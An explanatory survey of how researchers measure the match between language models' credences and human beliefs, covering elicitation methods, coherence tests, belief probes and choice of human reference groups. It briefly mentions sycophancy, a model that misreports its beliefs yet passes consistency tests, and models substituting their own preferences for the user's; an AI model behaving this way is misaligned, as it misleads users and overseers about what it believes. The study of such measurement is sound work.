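# Measuring how closely AI systems' beliefs match human beliefs, and validating the measures

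## What epistemic alignment means and what a metric of it consists of

Epistemic alignment is the closeness between what an AI system treats as true, likely or uncertain and what a specified group of people believes. "Epistemic" means related to knowledge and belief, and AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean getting a system to do what people want. The systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can answer questions in ordinary language. A metric of epistemic alignment is meant to express this closeness as a number. Researchers have proposed many such metrics, but none is an accepted standard.

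### One question, several kinds of agreement

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked a panel of respondents whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. The two groups were about equally confident. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. Prelec and colleagues suspect that the majority remembered only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city, and that the minority had an extra piece of evidence, the name Harrisburg.

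Suppose that 60% of people say yes (the share in a worked example by Prelec and colleagues), and that someone asks each of three imaginary language models the same question 100 times.

| | "Yes" answers in 100 | Same top answer as people | Distance from people's 60% | Correct answers in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | yes | 0 points | 40 |
| Model B | 98 | yes | 38 points | 2 |
| Model C | 2 | no | 58 points | 98 |

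Models A and B both agree with people if agreement means giving the same top answer, but only A does if it means assigning the same probabilities. Model C is the most accurate about geography, but it agrees least with people under either definition.

Model A's match is also less perfect than it looks. Among people, 60% is a split between individuals, each of whom may be fairly sure, while in the model it is one system going back and forth between answers. People can disagree with each other even when each of them is confident. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) had five annotators judge whether a photo caption supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Their confidence averaged 5.39 on a six-point scale when all five agreed, and still averaged 4.67 when they split three to two. A model that matches the split between people may therefore not match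 how unsure each person is.

A metric can also compare the reasons behind verdicts. The same annotators then judged each statement against the photograph itself, and they explained their verdicts both times. Riedler and colleagues compared 850 pairs of explanations. The annotator kept both the verdict and the reason in 234 pairs, and kept the verdict but changed the reason in 157. These pairs came from items where the pattern of disagreement had shifted, so the proportion will not hold for judgements in general. Still, comparing only verdicts would miss those 157 changes. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and argues that language models produce answers without the checking and revising by which people form beliefs, and that this gap persists even when the answers are accurate. On that view, a model's reasons never match a person's,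 however closely their answers agree.

### The basic terms

A credence is one believer's degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that Philadelphia is the capital thinks this is probably true but isn't certain. A response distribution is the share of responses that each answer to a question receives from a group, or from a model asked repeatedly. In the norms that *The One-Word Census* (2026) uses as its human baseline, 14% of people asked to name a fruit say "orange" first; across 105 language models, "orange" made up 3 of 828 answers. These answers are word choices rather than beliefs about facts, but response distributions for beliefs are calculated the same way. The reference distribution is the human distribution against which a model is scored.

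An epistemic state includes what an agent believes, how strongly, and how the agent would revise those beliefs given new evidence. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a case where language models failed only at revision. Prompted to play particular survey participants, the models accurately reproduced those people's initial confidence in religious and scientific claims. After a trusted expert called the mechanism behind a belief a mystery, the people lost confidence in their religious beliefs, while the models' religious confidence held steady. The models also lowered their confidence in scientific claims more than the people did.

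Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. About 70% of the claims a calibrated forecaster holds with 0.7 confidence turn out true. In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) measure calibration in the common way. They sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. This measure doesn't use human beliefs. They also measure uncertainty alignment, the extent to which a model is unsure about the same questions as people are. For the human side, they use either the spread of a group's answers or the average time people take to respond, treating hesitation as a sign of individual doubt. A well-calibrated model could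 still be unsure about questions that people find easy.

This section describes models as if they had beliefs. Philosophers dispute whether they do. But Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, find that for highly capable models, a single inferred "degree of belief" helps an observer predict answers to new prompts.

### Beliefs, values and the truth

Two people can share the belief that a dam will flood forty farms but disagree about whether to build it, which is a question of value. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) describes values as abstract goals that guide preferences across situations, norms as expectations about conduct in particular settings, and morals as judgements of right and wrong. None of these is an estimate of how things are, so a model could match a population on every estimate and still weigh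 the outcomes quite differently.

The two often get mixed because opinion surveys include questions about both, and researchers often score all the answers together. The alignment target is also often unclear. Dönmez and Falenska's annotators labelled the target in 281 computational linguistics papers, and the most common label was "underspecified". Readers therefore have to check what kind of question an "alignment score" is based on.

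Matching people's beliefs is also different from being right. Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that tests public knowledge of global trends, asked people in fourteen rich countries 12 factual questions with three options each (Gapminder, 2017). They averaged 2.2 correct answers, while random guessing would average 4. A model that reproduced their answers would have excellent epistemic alignment with the public but would do worse than random guessing. The foundation has since written an *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology* for putting 365 such questions to chatbots, with each option graded correct, wrong or very wrong. This tests accuracy, and would test epistemic alignment only if someone compared the chatbots' wrong answers with the public's.

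### Rival uses of the term

Several groups of researchers have taken up the phrase "epistemic alignment" with different things in mind.

*Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment as a match between how a user wants knowledge delivered and how the system delivers it. Each user has a profile that records how they trade the risk of false information against the risk of missing something, which presentations they prefer to which, and what they want included to support trust, such as citations. The system has a delivery profile of the same form. The two are misaligned when the distance between their profiles exceeds a threshold, d(E_u, E_s) > θ, but the paper leaves the choice of distance and threshold open. Clark and colleagues add that the system should not try to please the user at any cost, because that leads to sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with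 whoever is talking to it.

Boge (2026), in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, argues that a machine-learning system used in scientific research should have objectives that fit the research's ultimate aim, whether that is truth, knowledge or understanding. AlphaFold2, the protein-structure model, is a deliberate misfit. Its developers trained it for accurate prediction, and it gave little understanding to biologists who wanted to know how proteins fold. Boge worries more about accidental misfits. Particle physicists trained networks to reconstruct images of known particle jets, hoping that a failed reconstruction would flag unknown physics, but the error measure rewarded getting the bright pixels right. When other researchers swapped the "normal" and "anomalous" data, the detector stopped working because it had been responding to image complexity.

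Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind call for alignment with human epistemic goals, both individual and societal, in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026). They acknowledge that these goals conflict. A person's wish for a quick answer can undermine their wish to understand the subject, and societies disagree about what counts as good evidence.

The fourth use comes from a simulation with no people. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026) had four software agents search a grid of 2,500 cells for a hidden target. Each agent held a probability for every cell. They define epistemic alignment as the similarity of these belief distributions, and measure it as the average Jensen–Shannon divergence over all pairs of agents. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and rises to about 0.69 at maximum disagreement. They track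 correctness separately, as the probability the agents give to the target's actual cell. This separation matters because, when agents broadcast their leading guesses at every step, they were in close agreement in nearly all the searches that failed.

From here on, "epistemic alignment" has this fourth meaning, and the comparison is between a group of people and an AI system. It can be measured without first settling what good knowledge is or what users ought to want. But a lower divergence is not necessarily better or worse, as Farr and colleagues note. The other three meanings are about serving people's purposes, and a system could serve all of them while disagreeing with nearly everybody, as Model C does about Philadelphia. The definition is also harder to apply to people than to software, because a simulated agent's probabilities can be read directly and a person's can't. A language model's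 probabilities are not entirely readable either.

Other papers use the term, or variants of it, differently. *The Polite Liar* (2025) calls a model epistemically aligned when the force of its assertions is proportional to its evidence, which is close to calibration. *Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue* (2025) scores a single proposition by the fraction of the situations an agent considers possible in which that proposition is true. In *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026), "social-epistemic alignment" is the correlation between an agent's influence in a group and its competence. *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026) comes closest to the meaning used here. It studies pairs of people giving directions from mismatched maps, and also counts what each believes about the other's belief. If one map shows a landmark twice and the other once, the two people can be thinking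 of different places without noticing.

### The five parts of a metric

A metric of epistemic alignment needs a set of questions, a way to measure the AI's beliefs, a record of people's beliefs, a rule for comparing the two, and a use for the result. Changing any of these five can change the published score.

The first part of a metric is the set of questions. Riedler and colleagues tested models on the same statements the annotators had judged, once against the caption and once against the photograph, and scored each model by how often it matched the human majority's verdict. InternVL3.5-4B, a small model, scored 91.4% with captions and 54.8% with photographs.

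How the AI's belief is read matters about as much. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, told models to answer the World Values Survey as a typical member of each of 66 countries and regions would. They read the answers both from the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters as its next output and from the percentages it wrote out when asked for the whole distribution. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.765 by the first method and 0.875 by the second. For the three models they compared, the two methods gave the same top answer on only 56% to 68% of questions. The wording of the request also matters. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), models asked whether they agree with a statement, and then whether most people would, gave opposite answers in about 10% of cases.

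To represent human beliefs, researchers must choose a group of people and a way to summarize their answers. *Some notes on probability judgement* (2025) reproduces survey data in which people estimated how common various groups are. Atheists were 3% of the population; the mean estimate was 33% and the median 28%. A model that answers 28% therefore matches the median exactly but is five points below the mean. A group can also match a model by coincidence. Liu and colleagues found that Mongolia ranked second of the 66 groups in closeness to one model trained on almost no Mongolian text. Both the Mongolian answers and the percentages the model wrote out were spread almost evenly over the options.

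Changing the comparison rule can reverse a ranking. For Llama-3.1-70B, Liu and colleagues found that the written percentages gave a better match than the next-output probabilities when they compared whole distributions (0.865 against 0.804), but a worse one when they compared only top answers (0.791 against 0.813). A raw distance also needs a baseline. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) provides one by splitting the human sample at random into two halves and measuring the distance between them, since no model can reasonably be expected to match people more closely than the two halves match each other.

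The intended use determines which of these choices is right and whether a high score is desirable. A pollster who wants a model to stand in for survey respondents needs it to repeat the public's mistakes, and can use the written percentages. Someone who wants to know what the model will tell users needs the next-output probabilities, which give Qwen a lower score.

Outside polling, much of the interest comes from people who rely on a model's advice. Moore and colleagues suggest that if a model is unsure where a person would be unsure, users can interpret its uncertainty as they would a coworker's. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) offers some theoretical support. It proves that, for yes-or-no predictions, perfect alignment between the AI's confidence and the decision-maker's makes it possible to learn more efficiently how best to use the advice. Perfect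 alignment is a strong assumption, though, and Moore and colleagues also see a case for a model whose uncertainty differs from a person's, because it can compensate for that person's weaknesses.

Another reason to want epistemic alignment is that a model whose mistakes resemble human ones would at least make them where people already check. Howe argues in the talk *Epistemic Alignment* that risk grows with how severe and how surprising the worst mistakes are. An invented citation in a legal filing can be very expensive, partly because nobody thought to look for it, whereas a clumsy sentence does little harm.

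Marchal and colleagues warn that AI systems will increasingly write the material from which both people and later systems learn, so shared beliefs could drift without anyone deciding to change them. Asking models and a new sample of people the same questions every year might reveal such drift early. The record would need to include both sets of answers as well as the distance between them, because the distance shrinks in the same way whether the models have moved towards the people or the people towards the models.

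## Reading off what an AI system believes

Researchers have to infer a language model's credence in a claim, such as that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, from what the model writes or from the activity inside it as it runs. They can't look the credence up, because training sets billions of numerical weights and none of them is an entry for that claim. They mostly use one of five methods to infer it.

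| Method | What the researcher does | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | Reads the probability of each permitted answer | Open weights, or an interface that returns probabilities | One short run per question |
| Repeated sampling | Asks again and again, and counts the answers | Any model | Often 4 to 32 runs per question |
| Stated percentage | Asks for a number | Any model | One run per question |
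| Choices and bets | Asks for decisions with known payoffs | Any model | Several prompts per question |
| Probe | Trains a simple predictor on internal activity | Open weights | Labelled examples and a round of training, then one run per question |

### What each method picks up

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. To read its answer probabilities, a researcher poses a question with a fixed set of answers, takes the probability of each and rescales them to sum to 1. The rescaled figures leave out the probability the model gave to other tokens, which can be substantial. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, put yes-or-no questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. When a question joined two labels with "or", nearly 30% of the readings had less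 than 80% of the probability on "yes" and "no" together.

Forcing a yes-or-no answer can also obscure a model's credence. Someone with a credence of 0.6 who has to say yes or no will sensibly say yes every time. If a model does the same, it puts nearly all its probability on "yes", so Model B in the Philadelphia example, which answered yes 98 times in 100, could have a credence of 0.98 or 0.6.

Repeated sampling has the same weakness, though it lets the model reason before each answer. It also takes more computation. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses 4 runs per question by default and 32 for a set of competition mathematics problems. The extra runs may not help much. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) scores each method by how often it gives a right answer more confidence than a wrong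 one, so guessing would score 50. In mathematics, a single stated confidence scored 71.3 and agreement between two samples scored 70.5.

Any model can be asked for a percentage, but small models answer badly. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) audited several and found stated confidence 60 to 78 points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their answer probabilities. The numbers are also coarse. Li and colleagues collected 960 stated probabilities from Qwen and got only eight different values, and 70% of the answers were either 0.95 or 0.05. To get finer estimates, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* combines asking for a number with reading token probabilities. It has the model begin a decimal, then reads the probabilities of the ten possible next digits. If 7 and 8 are equally likely, the estimate is the average of 0.75 and 0.85, or 0.80.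 Another option is to avoid numbers, as *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) does with ten verbal grades from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

Researchers have not settled which of these readings is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons reached different conclusions, and shows that the ranking can depend on how it is measured, even for the same answers. A study's findings can also depend on which reading it uses. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave two older OpenAI models explanations that reached the right answer by guesswork or vague memory. They found that confidence rose slightly when measured from answer probabilities or repeated samples, but found no significant change in the percentages the models stated.

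Researchers can use bets to estimate a model's credence without asking how confident it is. A model that accepts a bet winning 2 points if an event happens and losing 1 if it doesn't appears to have a credence above one third. Each bet tests only one threshold, so the researcher needs several, and the inference assumes that the model values the points as instructed. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which models tended to fall back on their own preferences instead of the user's. A refused bet may therefore reflect caution rather than a low credence.

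Probes come closest to reading a model's beliefs directly from its internal activity. A researcher feeds a model statements labelled true or false, records its internal activity, and trains a simple predictor to tell the two groups apart. But the predictor may be detecting something other than truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain statements classified them almost perfectly from the fourth layer of processing onwards. Between the fourth and tenth layers, however, they systematically got negated statements backwards, classifying true ones as false, a problem that disappeared in the middle layers. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) warns that a probe trained on natural text may be tracking style, topic or how common a phrase is. Probes also transfer poorly between different kinds of task, according to research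 summarized in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), whose own answer to the question in its title is "Mostly Not".

The labels are awkward for a metric of epistemic alignment in particular. They come from the researcher, so the probe learns what separates true statements from false ones. The metric needs what the model *takes* to be true, including its mistakes. (Researchers can also train probes to predict human doubt, which is a different use.)

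### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder ask a model many questions about the same unknown quantity and check whether all its answers are consistent with a single number.

The researchers began with 500 cases in each of three domains. The three unknowns were whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the hidden-role party game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average response.

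Each of nine language models then received 16 prompts per case. Three asked for a likelihood, given as a number, a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or a choice among five ranges. The other thirteen asked for a decision. One was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other twelve presented the decision in three framings at four levels of risk. For example, a prompt might say that the model should screen if the probability is at least 20%, that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or that a bet wins 4 points or loses 1. In all three framings, the model should answer yes if its credence is above 20%. In general, a bet that wins *r* points or loses 1 is worth taking if the credence is above 1/(*r* + 1).

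The statistical model supposes that each case has a hidden belief *z* between 0 and 1. For decision *j*, the chance of a yes depends on *z* as follows:

logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j · logit(*z*), with β_j > 0

The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which converts a probability between 0 and 1 into a number with no upper or lower limit. β_j controls how sharply the decision responds to belief, and the two parameters together set the tipping point, the *z* at which yes and no are equally likely. For example, if α = 1.39 and β = 1, the tipping point is 0.2, and a model with a *z* of one third says yes two thirds of the time. If α = 2.77 and β = 2, the tipping point is the same, but a model with the same *z* says yes 80% of the time.

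Stated probabilities follow a Beta distribution, Beta(*z*φ, (1 − *z*)φ), which describes a quantity that varies between 0 and 1. The distribution's average is *z*, and its spread shrinks as φ grows. If *z* is 0.3 and φ is 20, the stated probabilities average 0.3 and typically differ from that average by about 0.1.

The test is informative because the formulas are simple and require a higher *z* to always make a yes more likely. With flexible enough formulas, one number could encode any pattern of behaviour. Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible curves and a second hidden number, but neither detectably improved the predictions.

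They estimated the parameters on one set of cases, separately for each model and domain. On new cases they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers alone and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. They also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation (R²). Less capable models scored much lower, and the scores broadly followed a general index of capability.

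For the strongest models, asking for a single probability was a fairly good substitute for the whole procedure, at least for yes-or-no unknowns like these. That one answer kept over 90% of the predictive performance (measured as concordance above chance) that all the other answers together provided. In weak models it kept much less.

High concordance doesn't establish that the value of *z* is right. The Beta formula sets the scale of *z* from the stated probabilities. If a model overstated every probability by ten points, *z* would also be ten points too high, which would invalidate a comparison with people's credences, but the ordering of cases would hardly change. The tipping points offer a partial check, since a model told to act when a probability exceeds 20% should switch to acting at a *z* of 0.2. Of the three models whose tipping points Smolin and Wilder plot, the strongest, GPT-5.6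 Terra, came closest to the instructed values. Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction.

### Whether choices fit the stated number

A stated probability may also leave out something the model uses when it acts. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for such omissions in four medical tasks. They asked four models for the probability of illness in one conversation and for a diagnosis in another, where the model could say the patient had the condition, say the patient didn't, or defer.

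Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 30% probability of being ill. If the patients it diagnoses as ill turn out to be ill more often than the ones it clears, its diagnoses contain information not captured by the stated probability. Yamin and colleagues found such information in all 16 combinations of model and task. The amount was small for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, where knowing the model's action as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by about 5% to 6% on average. For Llama 4 Scout, the reduction was 15%.

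They also tested whether, as the stated probability rises, choices shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. The choices clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others, the results were compatible with no shift over part of the probability range. In the remaining combination, Llama's choices in a task about children with fever shifted the wrong way at some point.

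Neither test assumes anything about how much weight the model gives to avoiding a missed diagnosis, which is an advantage over inferring credences from bets. But a pass is weak evidence that the model holds the credences it reports, because it shows only that some roughly rational decision-maker with those credences could have made the same choices. A model that misreported its beliefs and acted consistently with the false report would also pass.

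### Betting against a model

Credences about related claims should also be consistent with each other. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives a minimal example of credences that aren't. Exactly one of two events will happen, and an agent has a credence of 0.6 in one and 0.5 in the other. If it treats these credences as fair prices, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the first event happens, and 50 cents for the matching ticket on the second. It spends $1.10 and collects $1, so it loses 10 cents whichever event happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and one exists exactly when the credences break the axioms of probability.

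Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn this into a measurement. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of related events, such as a stock's return landing in a certain range the next day, with each question in a separate session. Then they computed the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked:

profit = max over *b* of min over *j* of Σ_i *b*_i (*M*_ij − *p*_i), with Σ_i |*b*_i| ≤ 1

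Here *p*_i is the stated probability of event *i*, *b*_i is the stake on it (negative for a bet against), and *M*_ij is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise.

In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model gave 0.4000 to a return just below zero, 0.3833 to a return just above zero, and 0.8167 to a return in either range. The first two should add up to the third, but they total only 0.7833. Suppose each probability is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the return falls in that range. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range makes 0.0111 whatever the return is. Andrews and Sarkar show that this profit equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent, which here means raising the first two by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount.

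This second reading is the useful one for a metric of epistemic alignment, because it gives a minimum error for the elicited credences without requiring the right answers. The average ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. If Mistral were as incoherent on survey questions as on stocks, a ten-point gap between it and the public would mean very little.

Andrews and Sarkar also added irrelevant remarks to prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. Mentioning that the user had drunk coffee that morning made the forecasts less coherent, and some remarks raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt nearly eliminated the profit. This only partly solves the problem, because people don't normally ask a chatbot for a full table of related probabilities, and answers given one at a time remain incoherent.

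Some of the incoherence comes from how the probabilities are read. Li and colleagues asked AI systems whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should sum to 1. The sum was off by an average of 0.293 for Qwen's answer probabilities and 0.122 for its stated probabilities. It was off by 0.064 for Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities instead of text. Qwen's two readings also erred in opposite directions. Qwen rejected both the claim and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs when judged by its answer probabilities. It rejected both in 10 pairs and accepted both in 47 when judged by its stated probabilities.

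However, coherent beliefs aren't necessarily accurate or humanlike. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. People break the axioms too, so making a model more coherent could make it less like them. In Yamin and colleagues' study, models that did well on tests of choices did not necessarily do well on a coherence test, so researchers interested in both need to run both kinds of test.

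### Speaking for oneself and speaking for others

Answers to opinion surveys are also hard to interpret, because a model may be expressing its own view or predicting what people would say. Liu and colleagues treat the percentages a model writes out as its knowledge of a group's opinions, and its answer probabilities as how it would behave. The two measures often give different top answers, and did so about as often whether or not the prompt named a group.

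The two readings also differ greatly in how evenly they spread over the answer options. Liu and colleagues scored this from 0 for a single answer to 1 for an even split. Across six models and three surveys, human answers averaged 0.75. The written percentages were a little too even, at 0.85, and the answer probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.32.

Part of the gap between the models' single answers and their written percentages arises because the prompts asked two different questions. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that the models' output contradicts their knowledge. One prompt told the model to simulate an answer, and the other told it to give percentages based on its understanding of how humans may respond. Both instructions stayed in place when no group was named, so the written percentages were always a forecast about people, and even the single answers were not quite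 the model's own opinion. Model C could correctly write that 60% of people think Philadelphia is the capital while answering no itself, without being inconsistent.

Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two readings, with a weight *w* on the answer probabilities and 1 − *w* on the written percentages. They choose the weight so that the mixture usually keeps the top answer from the answer probabilities and stays close to the shape of the written percentages. The mixture matched the model's actual top answer on 95.6% of questions, compared with 71.6% for the written percentages alone, but its distance from human answers was larger (33.8% compared with 28.8%). That is a reasonable compromise for someone simulating a survey, but the mixture is hard to interpret as a measure of belief because it blends an answer with a forecast. It would be better to report the two separately and add a prompt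 that plainly asks for the model's own view.

### The weights, the conversation or the persona

The same weights can produce different answers in different conversations, and a prompt can have them play a character, so treating "the model" as a single believer, as we have so far, is a simplification. Smolin and Wilder tested how much the answers depend on the conversation, using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning and sampled five stated probabilities after each. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities within a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written.

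A model can arrive at different credences from the same facts, depending on how its reasoning goes in each conversation. The conversations still have a lot in common, since answers from one line of reasoning helped to predict decisions made after another. Answers from the same line usually predicted them better.

Personas make it even harder to treat a model as a single believer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that a model's beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. When Liu and colleagues ask a model to answer as a typical Mongolian, any belief they elicit belongs at most to the character.

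A metric therefore has to specify whose belief it measures. To compare a model with a national population, it makes sense to average over many fresh conversations with no persona, and to report the spread as well as the average. Measuring what one user will hear after an hour of discussion requires a reading from that conversation. The spread between conversations is also different from doubt within any one of them. If the model gives a claim a probability of 0.9 at the end of five conversations and 0.3 at the end of five others, the average is 0.6, even though none of the conversations ended there.

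### Whether there is a belief to measure

Language models may have no beliefs to measure. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc describe text generation as a random walk through a network of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and one is drawn according to those probabilities. They argue that nothing in this process distinguishes true continuations from false ones. On their account, when a model writes "I'm not sure", it is producing a likely phrase with no internal signal of doubt behind it, and a larger model estimates the probabilities better but generates text in the same way.

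There is evidence against both claims. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings* describes a toy world in which each training text contains two statements, either both correct or both corrupted by noise. A model that uses the first statement to infer whether the text is truthful will predict the second one better. So next-word prediction can by itself reward tracking truth, at least where true statements tend to appear together.

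As for doubt, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarizes research which found that models compute a confidence signal while answering, store it next to the answer and retrieve it when asked how confident they are. The signal carries information that the token probabilities don't. The summary also reports that the internal signals for stated confidence and for calibration are separate, so the number a model states may not draw on the best information it has. None of this shows that models check and revise their views as people do, so the objection still largely holds on that point.

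Interpretationists reply that the objection uses the wrong test for belief. Smolin and Wilder quote the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* draws a similar view from Daniel Dennett and contrasts it with the view that a real belief needs an internal structure that represents the claim, such as a sentence in a language of thought.

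For an interpretationist, predicting thirteen decisions from one hidden number is direct evidence that a strong model has beliefs about kidney patients, and the poor predictions for weak models show that describing them as having beliefs is less accurate. Someone who agrees with Quattrociocchi and colleagues can reply that a good text predictor would naturally produce consistent text. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that models believe anything.

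A metric of epistemic alignment can use the interpretationist's predictive standard without settling whether AI systems really have beliefs. Under that standard, the number elicited from a model should predict its other answers and its choices, and this should be shown for the particular model and kind of question being scored. This is no stricter than the standard for people, since researchers often judge methods of eliciting human beliefs by how well the results predict actions, as Yamin and colleagues note. If a model fails, its score can still describe how closely its answers match people's answers, and should be labelled that way. The sceptics' objections should limit what we infer from a good score. If a model matches people's credences about vaccines, that is no evidence that it would change its mind for the same reasons they would.

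## Recording human beliefs and choosing whose beliefs count

Suppose that 60 people are certain Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and 40 are certain it isn't, so their average credence is 0.6. In a second group of 100 people, everyone has a credence of 0.6. A model with a credence of 0.6 matches both averages. But its mean distance from the individual credences is 0 in the second group and 0.48 in the first, where 60 people are 0.4 away and 40 are 0.6 away.

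A model that is certain of yes would be closer to the people in the first group, with a mean distance of 0.40, because it agrees completely with 60 of them. When a group is split, the model that best matches the average belief may not best match the individual members. A record of human beliefs therefore needs enough detail to distinguish disagreement among people from doubt within each person, and many surveys collect too little detail to do this.

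### Votes, credences, hesitation and labels

Most opinion surveys ask each person to pick one answer, so two groups with the same average credence can produce different results. One group might vote 60% yes, while the other votes 100% yes because everyone in it thinks yes is more likely. Even if people say yes whenever their credence is above one half and no whenever it is below, a 60% yes vote is compatible with any average credence from 0.30 to 0.80.

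Asking people for a percentage measures their credences directly, but the answers are rough. Many people round to the nearest ten, and some say 50% when they mean that they have no idea. Researchers can reward honesty by paying respondents according to their accuracy, for example 1 − (*x* − *p*)² dollars, where *p* is the stated credence and *x* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it isn't. Someone with a credence of 0.6 expects to earn 76 cents by stating 0.6, which is more than any other answer would earn, and 60 cents by stating 1. The scheme works only if respondents understand it and somebody can check the claim soon, so it is better suited to questions about state capitals than to forecasts for 2030.

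Response times are a third kind of record. Moore and colleagues treat slow answers as a sign of individual doubt. Response times are easy to record in an online survey and don't require people to think in percentages. But long questions take longer to read, some people press buttons slowly, and careless respondents may answer instantly without being sure. Comparing each answer with the same person's usual speed on questions of similar length removes some of this noise. The adjusted times still only rank questions from easy to hard, and can't be converted into credences such as 0.7.

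Researchers who build datasets for AI often have several people label the same item, and some keep all the labels instead of only the majority label. This gives a response distribution for each item, though often from very few people. If the public splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, the share of yes answers is typically off by about 22 percentage points among five randomly chosen annotators and by about 5 among 100. Like votes, labels don't show how confident people are, so a three-to-two split could come from five confident people or five hesitant ones. Riedler and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by also asking each annotator for a confidence rating. For most purposes, a vote plus a confidence rating seems the best compromise, provided that researchers publish the individual answers and not just the averages.

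### Whom to ask

No survey covers all adults worldwide, though they might seem the fairest reference for a model with users in most countries. The World Values Survey, one of the largest international opinion surveys, covered 66 countries in its most recent completed wave, but not Poland. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) therefore used Slovaks as a stand-in for Poles when testing whether a Polish model favoured Polish opinion. A worldwide average also needs a rule for combining countries. Counting each adult equally means India and China together supply over a third of the answers, while counting each country equally gives one Icelander thousands of times the influence of one Indian.

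The right answer to some survey questions depends on where the respondent lives. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, asked GPT-3.5 a survey question about how often police or soldiers interfere with people's private lives in the neighbourhood. It chose "not at all". In Singapore, 77% of people also said this doesn't happen, compared with 23% in Kenya. People in both countries may be right about their own neighbourhoods, but the model has no neighbourhood to describe.

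A single nation is much easier to survey, because a census describes its population. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, surveyed 51,993 Americans for its Public Record survey in late 2025, including people who don't use AI. A national reference suits a model that serves one country or a regulator who answers to one electorate, but it is hard to justify for a model sold worldwide, except by the convenience of the data.

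A company might prefer to count the beliefs of its own users, who will read its model's answers. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. These people had chosen to use Claude and to talk about it, so people who dislike or distrust chatbots are largely missing. A company that scored its model against its users could also improve the score by driving away those who disagree with the model.

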